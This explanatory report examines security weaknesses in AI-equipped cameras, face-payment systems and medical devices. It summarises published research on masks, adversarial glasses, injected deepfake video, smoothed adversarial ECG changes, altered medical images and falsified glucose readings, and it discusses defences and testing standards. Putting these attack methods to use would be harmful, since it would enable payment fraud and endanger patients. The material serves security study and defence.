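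Traffic lights have been vulnerable too. In 2014, University of Michigan researchers, with a road agency's permission, took control of signals in a network of nearly 100 junctions that used unencrypted radio and default passwords. They could change the timing or force the lights to flash red, but a separate safety circuit at each junction prevented them from turning conflicting directions green at the same time.

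The table compares the cases. It lists anyone who gained control of a device's functions as A2, because none of the four attacker levels is specifically for people who break in over the internet.

| Case | Attacker's access | Main flaw | What was exposed or changed | Effect on an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen Flock camera, 2026 | Holding the device (A3) | Key stored unencrypted on the camera | Video clips, software, login details | Not fooled or altered |
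| Flock Condor feeds, 2025 | Control panel (part of A2) | No login | Live video, 30 days of recordings | None known |
| Flock map, 2025 | A map service, no device | Exposed access key | Names, types and locations | None |
| Slovak speed cameras, 2026 | Remote control (A2) | Hidden phone numbers, open live view | Live video, possible control | None known |
| Verkada, 2021 | Administrator account (A2) | Flaw in a support server | Live and recorded video | None known |
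| Cameras near Ukraine, 2025 | Video feeds only | Weak passwords | Live pictures | None |
| Tehran traffic cameras, 2026 | Not public | Not public | Traffic video | None known |
| Californian crossings, 2025 | Button settings (A2) | Default passwords | Spoken messages | No model in the device |

### Ordinary security failures, or a risk that AI makes worse?

The flaws in the table are old ones that don't depend on AI. A camera with no neural network can also store its key in the wrong place, ship with a hidden phone number or stream to the internet without a password. The remedies are familiar too, and none involves changing a model. The OECD's *Flock Safety AI Cameras Exposed, Leading to Widespread Privacy Breaches* (2025) classes the open Condor feeds as an AI incident, although it gives the cause as a misconfiguration and missing encryption. That category describes the product better than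 the failure, so counting such incidents as attacks on AI would overstate how many there are.

The lack of known attacks on models is also weak evidence that the models are safe. An intruder who can watch a camera's video without a password has no reason to spend days computing adversarial examples, and a successful adversarial patch might go unnoticed.

The cases only partly support the argument that AI on the device makes a break-in more serious because a smart camera stores richer data. The Condor's tracking did make the open feeds worse, since the camera itself zoomed in on people's faces. But the stolen licence-plate camera held short clips, while the searchable record of plates, vehicles and places sat on Flock's servers. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People Not Cars* reports that police can also search some Flock cameras for a person by description, such as an orange vest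 and a construction hat. One such search can cover hundreds of cameras, so the main concern is an intruder reaching the central system.

Local AI could reduce what a thief gets if the camera deletes each frame after analysing it. The Flock camera needed its detector to decide which frames to upload, but that task didn't require keeping thousands of clips. The maker and the city choose how long a device keeps its pictures, and that choice matters more here than where the model runs.

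The argument about shared designs is stronger. Flock's old Android version and shared access key are worrying because the company has so many cameras. If every camera had its own key and login, someone who physically broke into one would get only that camera's data. With a shared key, the same break-in could expose cameras in thousands of towns, and a city would gain little from guarding its own cameras well. All 279 Slovak cameras had the same supplier, and at Verkada one account gave access to everything.

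Mass-produced cameras share designs even without AI, but a neural network adds weights that can also be copied. The detector in the stolen Flock camera needed its weights to run, so they must have been on the device, though perhaps in the part that stayed encrypted. If the published copy contains readable weights, anyone who downloads it can prepare white-box attacks on other cameras with the same model. There is no evidence yet that anyone has done this.

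Attackers could also get in through the people who train the model. Flock accidentally exposed training material and a panel that tracked its labellers' work, according to 404 Media's *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers to Build its Surveillance AI*. The company hires the labellers through the freelance site Upwork, and some are in the Philippines. Nothing suggests that they poisoned any data, but a poisoned label would affect every camera that received the resulting model, much as a compromised shared key would.

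### Who should check the cameras?

Flock hired the security firm Bishop Fox to test its products between January and March 2026, with access to all its source code. The testers found two critical and seven high-severity flaws. Flock Safety's *Flock Security Testing 2026* reports that the company has fixed them and that the fixes were independently verified. Van Pelt notes that only customers can obtain the full report, so researchers and residents have to rely on the company's summary.

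A clean test result may also cover very little. Flock said in its summary, published on 22 September, that none of the findings had led to outsiders accessing customer data. Three days later, its lawyers wrote that Michael had used the exposed map key to take confidential data. Both statements can be true because the key was a separate flaw, which Flock had closed before the test began. But anyone who read only the summary would have been misled.

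In August 2026 Flock made misuse detection mandatory for all customers. In some places it also cut the default time for keeping data from 30 days to a week, Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026) reports. A shorter period limits what an intruder can find. Security Management's *Clocking Flock* points out that many of the changes work only if customers enforce them, which leaves police forces largely checking themselves.

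Yusaku Fujii, a professor at Gunma University in Japan, proposes an outside body that he calls the Recorder. Zorz (2026), in *Who watches the AI watching your street?*, describes how it would work:

1. A city runs its AI behind a firewall that the Recorder controls.
2. Before any result leaves, the operator declares which cameras it used, for what period and for what purpose.
3. The Recorder compares the declaration with the legal rules and writes its decision in a log that is hard to alter. It cannot see the footage or the results.
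4. Auditors arrive unannounced and compare some of the declarations with what the operator actually released.

The audits are essential because an operator can lie. Someone might declare a search for a missing child and use the pictures to follow a former partner, and the Recorder would approve it. Fujii wants the expected penalty to exceed the expected gain:

chance of being caught × penalty > gain from misuse

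If auditors catch one false declaration in 50 and the misuse is worth €1,000 to the operator, the penalty has to be above €50,000. Nobody knows either number in advance, and Fujii expects cities to adjust both from experience. He concedes that operators could gain influence over the Recorder that oversees them, and that it would enforce unfair rules as faithfully as fair ones.

Fujii has not shown that residents would accept the system. In an earlier experiment he put 11 cameras on streetlight poles and notified all 2,218 households in the area. Residents gave favourable opinions, but he did not measure whether they changed their routes or behaviour, as his definition of acceptance requires.

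His proposal targets misuse by people authorized to use the cameras. It would have done little against the break-ins, because someone who steals a camera or views it through an unprotected web page never passes through the Recorder's firewall. To check for those flaws, an inspector could take a camera from a pole without warning, as stegan0gram did, and examine how much footage it holds and whether its keys open any other camera.

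## How can payment by face be cheated?

A thief can cheat face payment by showing the camera a false face, by replacing the camera's video, or by exploiting a bug in the software around the face model. Each method has worked in tests on commercial phones, apps or online services, but few crimes against automated face checks are well documented.

Face payment is most common in East Asia. *Paying with your face* (Mortimer, Keating and colleagues) cites an estimate of 495 million users in China in 2021, about a third of the population. In South Korea, the payment app Toss launched FacePay nationwide in September 2025. TrendWatching, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that 4.8 million people have signed up since then and that about 330,000 shops, cafés and restaurants have face scanners. Toss expanded to department stores and cinemas in October 2026 (McConvey, 2026, *Toss expands facial recognition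 payments to department stores, cinemas*). Its rival Naver is distributing terminals that work with shops' existing tills, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver and Toss Accelerate Facial Recognition Payments*.

The service is spreading elsewhere. By November 2025, passengers in six Russian cities had paid by face for more than 1.2 million rides, according to Sberbank figures in Biometric Update's *Biometric payments gaining popularity across Russia, Japan*. The financial app Revolut began a pilot in Britain in September 2026 (Burt, 2026, *Revolut launches face biometrics payments to new retail POS system*).

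### From the camera to the charge

A face payment has six steps:

1. Capture: the terminal or phone takes one or more pictures, sometimes with an infrared or depth sensor as well.
2. Face detection: a small model finds the face, and the software rejects pictures that are too dark, blurred or turned to the side.
3. Liveness check: another model scores whether the camera is looking at a live person or at a photograph, screen or mask.
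4. Conversion: a neural network turns the face into a vector, a list of perhaps 512 numbers. Its training makes pictures of the same person produce similar vectors.
5. Comparison: the software measures how similar this vector is to one or more enrolled vectors, and accepts a match above a set threshold.
6. Authorisation: the payment provider checks the account, the amount and any second factor, such as a password, and then charges the customer.

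*Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three arrangements for where these steps run. A phone that unlocks by face runs them all itself. At a border gate, the operator controls both the camera and the computer that compares the faces. In many payment and banking apps, the customer's phone takes the pictures and a server compares the faces.

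Gonzalez and Moles (2022), in *Facial Recognition Research*, traced the steps of face recognition on one phone, the OnePlus 7 Pro. Ordinary software detected the face, scored its liveness and calculated its features, and only the comparison with the enrolled face took place in the phone's trusted execution environment. A malicious program with enough control over the phone might therefore be able to falsify the liveness score, even though it could not reach the enrolled face.

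A provider has good reason to compare faces on a server and leave capture, face detection and perhaps the liveness check to the shop terminal. A terminal could store the vectors of a whole customer base, since 4.8 million vectors of 512 four-byte numbers take up about 10 gigabytes, but every stolen terminal would then hold biometric data on millions of people.

### False matches and false rejections

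Face recognition programs commonly compare two vectors, a and b, by the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose the threshold is 0.60. A customer who scores 0.72 in good light may score only 0.57 in dim light, which is a false rejection. A stranger who scores 0.61 against the same customer is a false match. Raising the threshold to 0.65 would stop the stranger but reject more genuine customers.

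The number of comparisons matters as much as the threshold. If customers first say who they are, the system makes one comparison. If they only look at the camera, it has to search everyone enrolled. For a false-match rate f and N enrolled people, the chance that an outsider matches somebody is:

1 - (1 - f)^N

The table assumes a false-match rate of one in a million.

| People searched | Chance that an outsider matches somebody |
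|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 480 | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 4.8 million | 99.2% |

In a search of 10,000 people, one outsider has a 1 percent chance of being matched to somebody else's account, but if a gang of 100 outsiders tries, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of them can pay with one. At this rate, a search of all 4.8 million Toss users would match almost any outsider. A service of that size therefore needs a much lower false-match rate or a way to narrow the search. Asking for the last four digits of a phone number would cut 4.8 million people to about 480. The formula also treats everyone as equally easy to confuse, but a twin or a sibling is far more likely to match than a stranger.

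Alipay's first shop system, at a restaurant in Hangzhou in 2017, offered a phone number check for greater security (Biometric Update, *Alipay launches facial recognition-based payment system at fast food restaurant in Hangzhou*). Typing a phone number helps prevent accidental matches but does little against a thief who targets someone whose number they know. A secret such as a password is more useful against that thief, and the Chinese card company UnionPay required one after the face scan when it launched its service in 2019 (Biometric Update, *Facial recognition payments not a hit yet in China*).

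### Photographs and masks

In a presentation attack, the thief shows the camera a photograph, screen or mask. This requires only the lowest level of access (A1). Gonzalez and Moles tried photographs and masks of five people on five Android phones that relied on a single front camera, usually with 20 attempts per person. Every phone unlocked for a photograph or mask of at least one person.

More recently, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *UiAs*, tested face unlocking on phones and tablets, using three models from each of four manufacturers and making 30 attempts per device. No flat picture worked, but custom-made 3D masks, which cost about $2,000 each, succeeded in 64 percent of attempts on average, ranging from 37 to 83 percent depending on the manufacturer. The researchers argue that a thief could reconstruct a victim's face from photographs on social media.

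Even at the lowest of these rates, an attacker who makes three independent attempts would succeed at least once 75 percent of the time. Limiting attempts therefore matters, but it also affects genuine customers whom the system has wrongly rejected.

A printed photograph may still work if the attacker changes the lighting. Cao, Zhu and colleagues used a computer search to find colours of light that made a liveness model accept printed faces, then lit the prints with an ordinary colour-changing lamp (*Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, 2024). More than 96 percent of the prints passed the liveness model, and 88 percent passed all the liveness, quality and matching checks. This was a laboratory system, so the figures do not show how often the method would work in a shop.

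*Ghost Attack* (2026) adapts Pepper's Ghost, a stage illusion in which a sheet of glass reflects a second image into the scene. In laboratory tests, the attack fooled five open-source recognition models and three liveness models to varying degrees, without access to the models' internal values or answers.

### What infrared and depth sensors add

A depth sensor measures the distance to many points on the face, so it can detect a flat photograph, where the nose is no closer to the camera than the cheeks. An infrared camera helps detect a face replayed on a screen, which looks dark because screens typically give off little light at the wavelengths the camera records. *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) points out that payment machines are standardised and stay in one place, so makers can fit them with several kinds of camera. The public setting also makes it harder for a criminal to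 keep trying.

However, a good mask has a nose of the right shape, and Chen and colleagues note that it warms up on the wearer's face, which also weakens thermal checks. They therefore tried aiming radar and sound waves at the face, because skin reflects them differently from silicone or resin. A simple combination of the two was 98 percent accurate on people whose measurements it was trained on, but only 58 percent on others. Their improved method reached 93 percent on new people, which still means about one wrong decision in 15, too many for a busy till.

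Depth and skin checks can't establish that the owner agrees to the payment. Apple's Face ID measures depth and also checks that the user is paying attention. In 2019 Tencent researchers got past the attention check by putting glasses with taped lenses on the owner, according to Gizmodo's *Researchers Say They Tricked Apple’s FaceID*. The method required the owner to be unconscious.

### How laboratories test liveness checks

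The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 describes how to test defences against presentation attacks. It uses two error rates:

APCER = attacks accepted as genuine / all attacks

BPCER = genuine attempts rejected as attacks / all genuine attempts

APCER stands for attack presentation classification error rate, and BPCER for bona fide presentation classification error rate. A product that rejects everybody has an APCER of zero and a BPCER of 100 percent, so neither rate means much without the other. Laboratories also have to report the APCER separately for each type of attack. If they averaged the results, a phone that stopped every photograph but accepted 64 percent of masks would look much better.

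A small test proves little even when every attack fails. A mask that works 9.5 percent of the time would still fail all 30 attempts in one test out of 20. These rates also cover only the liveness check, and a thief must match the victim's face as well, so a payment provider needs to test the whole sequence.

### Adversarial glasses and stickers

A thief can wear a pattern, computed with the gradient methods described earlier, that pushes the face's vector towards the victim's. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) traces this approach to Sharif and colleagues, who in 2016 printed patterns on paper and stuck them to glasses frames. Each print cost about 22 cents. Three of the researchers each tried to impersonate two randomly chosen people. Four of the six attempts fooled the model in about 88 to 100 percent of the photographs, and the other two in about 16 percent. The researchers had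 full knowledge of the two models, one of which could recognise only 10 people and the other only 143, and they took the photographs in a room without outside windows.

RealAI, a Chinese company with roots in Tsinghua University, later tried printed glasses on 20 commercial phones. Kang (2021) reports in *Special glasses make face recognition of 19 Android phones useless* that all 19 Android phones unlocked within 15 minutes, while the iPhone 11 stayed locked. The iPhone's depth sensor may explain the difference. The testers also passed the face checks of several government and financial apps, and opened a bank account online in another person's name. Kang's short news report omits the number of failed attempts, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate per attempt.

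*Face De-Identification* concludes that liveness checks can detect flat accessories and that such accessories work less well against commercial systems. Researchers have responded by making the accessories three-dimensional. *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (2023) describes 3D-printed pieces that cover part of the face, such as the eyes and nose. Wearing them raised the average similarity to the victim from 22 to 82 percent on one commercial recognition service and from 9 to 84 percent on another. Four commercial liveness services accepted pictures of the wearers in 41 to 48 of 50 cases.

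Against complete products, the same pieces worked about half the time. The researchers tested two phones and two automated surveillance or access systems. The attack succeeded for 23 of 50 attacker-victim pairs on one product, and for 6, 7 and 3 of 10 pairs on the other three. It relied on transfer, so a thief would not need to steal the product's model.

Wang, Liu and colleagues built glasses with infrared lasers instead, partly because visible patterns look suspicious and often have limited success in practice. A cashier may well notice a printed nose, but nobody is there to notice it at an unattended terminal or when the thief uses a phone at home.

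### Injected and deepfaked video

*Virtual camera detection* (2025) describes two kinds of injection attack on face checks. A thief can send a prepared picture or video through software that imitates a camera, or film their own face and have a program replace it with the victim's in real time. Infrared and depth sensors don't stop either attack if the app accepts video from another source.

*Seeing is Living?* (2022) tested deepfakes, each made from a single photograph, against the liveness services of six vendors. The researchers used photographs of 40 people to test the five vendors that offered a check requiring only a silent video. The best deepfake program got at least 40 percent of its videos past each of these vendors, and more than 90 percent past one of them. Some services required the user to read out digits, but this added little protection because most of them did not check whether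 the lips matched the digits. Others required head movements, and one of these still accepted up to 80 percent of the fakes.

The same services rejected many genuine videos, with acceptance rates ranging from 25 to 97 percent. One vendor's deepfake detector passed about 60 percent of the videos from one deepfake program but only 37 percent of the genuine ones.

Newer tests suggest that the problem persists. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) tried to get past ten commercial services that estimate a user's age from a selfie, with up to three attempts for each combination of method and material. Showing the camera a screen worked on five services. Injecting video worked on nine when the service ran on a simulated phone, and on seven when it ran on a real phone whose operating system the researchers controlled. One of the most successful tools was an ordinary face filter like those in social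 media apps. Age checks are an easier target than payment because any adult's face will do, but the liveness problem is much the same.

Two of the services flashed random colours on the screen and checked for their reflection on the user's face. This stopped prepared videos on the real phone, but not live filters on the simulated phone, where the researchers could control the whole video stream.

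### Catching a live face swap

Random instructions can expose a face swap because the face-swapping program has to redraw an unusual pose or a partly covered face in real time. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, tested this in 108 sessions with six volunteers and two such programs. Their system missed 2 of the 72 attacks (an APCER of 2.8 percent). It also rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions (a BPCER of 11.1 percent), and at that rate a shop would turn away one honest customer in nine.

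The movements made attacks easier to detect. While the volunteers sat still, a randomly chosen attack looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine session 88 percent of the time. This rose to 99 percent once they followed instructions. But covering part of the face with a hand made one of the programs harder to detect, probably because it had a function for keeping hands in front of the false face. The movements also took about a second longer in attack sessions, though a faster computer might remove that delay. The test used only six volunteers and two programs, so the error rates could be quite different in wider use.

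A certificate under ISO/IEC 30107-3 does not show that a product resists injection through a virtual camera, which Firc and colleagues point out is outside that standard. A separate European specification, CEN/TS 18099, covers injection. According to *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026), the European standards body ETSI now requires services that verify people's identity remotely to have independent tests under this specification. A buyer who asks only whether a product has passed a liveness test may therefore get a product that nobody has tested against injected video.

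Injection is much harder at a shop counter, where the thief would have to open the terminal or take over its software while staff are nearby. On their own phone, the thief has as much time and control as they like. If the payment app lets people enrol a new face after a remote check, a thief might get past that check once and then pay in shops with their own face. Every depth sensor and liveness test would correctly accept it because it is a real face.

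### Flaws in the software around the model

Some attacks succeed even if the liveness and recognition models both give correct results. Zhang and colleagues found a flaw that allowed this in a Chinese insurance app with 240 million users. The system did not ensure that both steps examined the same person, so an attacker could pass the liveness check with their own face and then replace the uploaded picture with a photograph of the victim. The server then matched the photograph to the victim's enrolled face.

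The researchers searched 43,422 Android apps from 2021 and identified 2,213 that appeared to verify faces on a server. They then examined the most widely used face-verification libraries, which 95 percent of those apps contained. Most of the systems, including those in WeChat and Alipay, China's largest payment apps, were vulnerable to at least one of four attacks. The vendors fixed all the reported flaws before publication, but WeChat needed three rounds because the researchers kept finding ways around its repairs.

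*Living a Lie* (2024) reports similar results for 18 face recognition libraries. More than half had security flaws, mostly in the liveness check. Many companies share these libraries, so the flaws affected about 40 percent of the 802 apps that used them. An attacker could exploit the flaws cheaply and without a deepfake.

Dedicated face terminals have software flaws too. In 2024 the security company Kaspersky reported 24 flaws in a ZKTeco terminal that opens doors by face or QR code. One flaw could let a stranger pass as an authorised user by showing a specially made QR code instead of a face. Payment terminals also combine a camera, a database and a network connection, and their makers could make the same kinds of mistake.

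The remedy is to have the server choose the instructions, check the video for liveness, and compare the face from that same video with the enrolled one. The app can also report whether somebody has tampered with the phone, but Zhang and colleagues warn that an attacker who controls the phone may be able to falsify the report.

### Which methods have criminals used?

The simplest documented method is to use the victim's real face. In 2021 a court in Nanning, China, jailed a man who had taken about 150,000 yuan from his former girlfriend while she slept. He unlocked her phone with her finger and lifted her eyelids to pass the face check in Alipay. A mask detector could not have prevented this, because the face was real and alive, but a password he didn't know might have.

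Criminals have also injected video. In 2021, Shanghai prosecutors described a case in which two people bought photographs and personal details, animated the faces to make them nod and blink, and used phones with hijacked camera feeds to send the videos to a government tax system. They used the false identities to issue fake invoices worth about 500 million yuan. The system handled tax registration rather than payments, but many payment apps use the same kind of remote check.

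Criminals have used masks and deepfakes to steal large sums by deceiving people rather than face recognition models. Chen and colleagues mention a fraudster who wore a mask to impersonate France's defence minister and took tens of millions of euros. Firc and colleagues cite the case of an employee who transferred $25 million after a video call with a deepfaked finance director. These cases show that criminals can obtain convincing false faces, but not that a payment terminal would accept them.

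None of these crimes involved adversarial glasses, coloured light or reflected faces, which so far appear to have been used only in research. That fits a survey by Cao and colleagues, in which industry professionals rated simple, visible attacks as a greater threat than sophisticated, hidden ones. It also fits the costs, since a $2,000 mask makes little sense for stealing coffee, while a thief with a single phone can use injected video to target one bank account after another. The record is probably incomplete, because a provider that quietly refunds a customer has little reason to publish how the thief got in.

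## How could an attacker misuse a medical device that runs a model?

An attacker could make a medical device miss an illness, raise a false alarm or give the wrong dose of a drug. Researchers have fooled models that interpret heart signals, medical images and glucose readings, but they tested these attacks on stored data, not on patients. Falsifying a sensor's readings or breaking into a poorly secured monitor often takes less effort than fooling a model.

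### Models on the body and models on a server

Some medical devices do their computing next to the patient. An Apple Watch checks a 30-second heart recording for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. Butterfly's handheld ultrasound probe plugs into a phone or tablet, where an app can estimate how full a bladder is. The Omnipod 5, an insulin pump worn on the skin, receives a glucose reading every five minutes and adjusts the dose itself.

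However, the Omnipod's controller is not a neural network. Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues wrote in *GlucOS* (2024) that no automatic insulin system yet used a deep network. Simpler methods give doses that doctors can explain and check, and a network's wrong prediction could kill a patient.

Other products have a sensor on the body but run the model elsewhere. With DreaMed Advisor Pro, an app that recommends insulin doses, a glucose meter sends readings to the patient's phone over Bluetooth, and the phone passes them to a server that runs the model. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024) examined this app and 20 other products, chosen to cover many medical specialities. Patients use only three of the products in the paper's main table, and clinicians use the rest, mostly to interpret images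 and signals.

The access an attacker needs depends on where the model runs. They must reach the image file or the hospital network if it runs on a hospital server, and the sensor, the radio link, the phone or the device itself if it runs on a wearable. A wearable may also expose its training data to membership inference, or stop working if somebody drains its battery.

### Altered heart recordings

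*Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2019), which appeared in a journal in 2020, describes the best-known attack on a heart-signal model. The researchers used 8,528 single-lead recordings, the type smartwatches make, each lasting 9 to 60 seconds. They took a network that had won a 2017 competition, trained it on 90 percent of the recordings and tested it on the rest, of which it classified about 88 percent correctly.

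An ordinary PGD attack left square steps in the voltage curve, which no heart produces. When specialists saw an original next to its altered version, they picked out the altered one 95 percent of the time. The researchers therefore smoothed the alteration:

altered signal = original signal + smooth(θ)

Here θ is a list of changes, one for each moment of the recording, and the smoothing replaces each change with a weighted average of its neighbours. Smoothing an attack only after it was finished could ruin it, because neighbouring rises and falls partly cancel. Han and colleagues calculated the gradient through the smoothing step, so the search moved towards changes that still worked after smoothing.

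The smoothed attack changed the diagnosis for 74 percent of the recordings that the network had classified correctly. Two specialists compared 250 altered recordings with the originals and judged that an average of 246.5 pairs showed the same kind of rhythm. They could now pick out the altered version only 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In *ECGadv* (2019), three cardiologists also gave altered recordings the same labels as the originals. The researchers suggest that cardiologists judge rhythm by the spacing of the peaks, which the attack hardly changed, and interpret small ripples as instrument noise.

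Both the network and the attack are now old, and Han and colleagues altered stored recordings and knew the network's weights in full. On a live watch, an attacker would have to add the changes in real time, without knowing exactly when the next beat would come. Small errors might not matter much, since adding random noise still produced working attacks for 87.6 percent of the altered recordings. But random noise is different from bad timing, and the signal would also have to pass through the watch's own filters. Researchers have since designed heart-signal networks to resist such attacks, for example in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*.

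### Altered medical images and billing fraud

Much of the research on attacks against medical models concerns images, which hospitals often analyse on servers. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues trained three networks to detect diabetic eye disease, a collapsed lung and melanoma. The table shows the networks' accuracy.

| Pictures | Eye photographs | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
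|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Faint changes, weights known | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Faint changes, weights unknown | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, weights unknown | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch cut from an ordinary medical picture | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

For the attacks that did not use the target model's weights, the researchers used a separately trained network with the same architecture. That favours the attacker, but many medical models do start from the same few public networks. Clinics also take pictures in standard positions and lighting, so an attack does not need to work from many angles as it would in the street. A portable scanner with a similar network would probably be vulnerable to the same attacks.

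The researchers consider money the most likely motive. American dermatologists often earn a fee for each procedure, and one in Florida received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary ones. If an insurer required a model to confirm each diagnosis, a dishonest doctor could alter the photographs of borderline cases. A drug company could make tumours seem to shrink in a trial. An insurer could hide signs of eye disease to avoid paying for surgery.

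Submitting another patient's picture would be riskier than faintly altering the patient's own, which keeps its identifying features. X-rays and retinal photographs are often as individual as fingerprints, so an insurer could compare them with earlier pictures of the same patient. *Jekyll* (2021) also treats fraud as the main motive, but it uses generative models to forge the pictures instead of adversarial examples.

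These fraud schemes were hypothetical. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) brought the warning to a wider audience in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning*. Ridley (2019), in *Are AI algorithms vulnerable to manipulation by users?*, reports that these researchers knew of no such attack in health care, although "upcoding", choosing billing codes that pay more than the treatment justifies, was common. The researchers suggested that devices store a hash of each picture when they take it, which would reveal later changes to the picture but not an adversarial patch stuck on the camera's lens.

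### A false glucose reading

An automatic insulin system turns a number into a drug dose, so a false number can do direct harm. A simple controller calculates:

correction dose = (reading - target) / fall per unit - insulin still active

Suppose the target is 110 mg/dL (milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood) and one unit of insulin lowers the level by 50. A patient with a true level of 100 and no active insulin needs no correction, because (100 - 110) / 50 = -0.2 units. If an attacker changes the reading to 250, the calculated dose becomes (250 - 110) / 50 = 2.8 units. That is nearly five times the 0.6 units that would take this patient from 100 down to 70, the threshold for low glucose.

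Nobody can remove insulin once the pump has delivered it, and it can take up to six hours to act fully. The patient can eat sugar to raise their glucose, but severe low glucose can cause unconsciousness, seizures or death. The controller subtracts the insulin that is still active, so it won't give another 2.8 units five minutes later. But if the false reading of 250 continues, the controller will replace the insulin as it wears off.

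Elnawawy and colleagues tested this kind of attack on a neural network that predicts glucose levels. Dreamed's model is confidential, so they used a public one, with eight weeks of recorded data from each of six patients. They assumed an attacker could intercept the Bluetooth link, as earlier research suggested, and read meal and insulin records on the phone. The attacker raised the glucose readings to at least 125 before meals or 180 after them, and the attack succeeded if the network then predicted a high level.

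| True state | Attack before meals | Attack after meals |
|---|---|---|
| Normal glucose | 67.4% to 100% | 44.2% to 97.9% |
| Low glucose | 72.4% to 100% | 28.0% to 100% |

The ranges run from the least to the most vulnerable patients. The false readings were in the high range, so a rule that used only the latest reading would have failed every time. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the danger of trusting an unprotected sensor than of a weakness specific to neural networks. It also tested only the predictions, and no pump delivered insulin.

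### Dose limits, trend checks and alarms

GlucOS is an insulin system that runs on an iPhone and limits how much harm a bad model can do. A neural network proposes a dose, and a much simpler controller calculates its own dose from the current readings. Over any three hours, the network's total can exceed the simple controller's by at most three hours' worth of background insulin, which is the insulin a patient needs even without eating. If the network's dose was too high, the body's own glucose production gradually uses up the excess.

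Venugopalan and colleagues tested these limits on 21 simulated patients. The table shows the share of time with glucose between 70 and 180.

| Neural network | Without limits | With limits |
|---|---|---|
| Working correctly | 88.4% | 86.8% |
| Giving ten times the proper dose | 0% | 78.2% |

The simple controller alone achieved 82.5 percent, so the limits kept most of the network's benefit. They also cover an attack that needs no hacking, in which a restaurant serves amounts of carbohydrate chosen to make the network err.

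But GlucOS relies on the glucose sensor being accurate. A false reading of 250 would lead both the network and the simple controller that is supposed to restrain it to choose the wrong dose. A fixed limit on the dose would still work. If the pump could give at most 0.5 units of correction per hour, the first hour's insulin would lower the patient's glucose from 100 to 75 instead of far below 70. This leaves time to notice the problem, but a patient whose glucose really was 250 would have to wait more than five hours for the full correction.

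A trend check can reject a sudden jump in glucose readings from 100 to 250 mg/dL, because glucose rarely changes by more than a few mg/dL per minute. But an attacker could raise the reported value by another 10 mg/dL at each five-minute reading and reach 250 in 75 minutes, which might look like the effect of a meal.

GlucOS uses a different trend check, which compares the measured change in glucose with the change predicted from the insulin. If glucose falls at least 30 mg/dL per hour faster than predicted, the phone stops the insulin, and after two hours it hands control to the patient. This protects someone who is exercising, for instance, but it would not help if false readings hid the fall. A system could also react when glucose does not drop after a large dose, but an unreported meal or a blocked tube can cause the same pattern.

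Alarms also depend on accurate sensor readings. GlucOS fits a line to the last 20 minutes of readings and warns the patient if low glucose seems likely within 15 minutes. Six students who used these alerts for two months spent less time with low glucose. An early version needed an internet connection, and one participant stopped receiving alerts on a canoe trip, so the researchers moved the calculation to the main app on the phone. However, the app still won't warn a patient whose glucose is falling too low if the sensor falsely reports 250 mg/dL.

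The patient needs a second way to check the glucose reading, such as a finger-prick test with a separate meter. Symptoms such as shaking and sweating can also reveal low glucose, though someone who is asleep may miss them. *Learning from the Good Ones* (2025) describes a system in which an anomaly detector screens each reading and the patient approves every dose. Approval helps if the patient has reason to doubt the reading, but otherwise they may well accept a dose that fits a false one. Han and colleagues recommend a way to prove that data has not changed since the sensor recorded it. This would stop a forged Bluetooth message but would not catch a wrong measurement by the sensor itself.

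An attacker could also change the pump's commands without altering the readings. If software sent a command for three units twice, the pump would deliver six. GlucOS compares the commands it issued with those the pump is about to receive. In a test with a pump attached to a stuffed animal, GlucOS detected every added, missing or altered command.

### The Contec patient monitor

In January 2025, the US cybersecurity agency (CISA) and the US regulator of drugs and medical devices (FDA) warned about the Contec CMS8000, a Chinese-made monitor that displays heartbeat, blood pressure and other vital signs. CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* described a hidden function that could let outsiders change the monitor's software. The monitor also sent patient data to a fixed internet address. FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* advised users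 to disconnect the monitor from all networks, and to stop using it if they relied on remote monitoring.

The security company Claroty bought a monitor, read its memory chip and disputed the word "backdoor". Its researchers point out in *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?* that the manual lists the address and tells hospitals to assign it to their own central server. Contec's mistake was to choose an address on the public internet instead of one reserved for private networks. If a hospital had not set up its network as the manual instructed, the monitor could send data outside the hospital or fetch an update from an unknown server. Claroty could start an update only by pressing a button on the monitor during startup, and found no update server at the public address.

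CISA's revised advisory of February 2025, *Contec Health CMS8000 Patient Monitor (Update A)*, listed another flaw, which Claroty had reported, and explained that a user could also trigger the original function from the monitor's menu, but it kept the label "backdoor". Claroty's view that the function was not a deliberate backdoor fits the evidence better, since a manufacturer is unlikely to print a secret address in its manual, but the flaw is dangerous whatever the intention. In 2022, Claroty demonstrated that it could use the flaw to display false vital signs and disable a monitor.

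Contec's patch, announced by the FDA in July 2025, fixes the vulnerability by removing all networking from the monitor. Staff now have to be in the room to see the readings, though some patients depend on remote monitoring.

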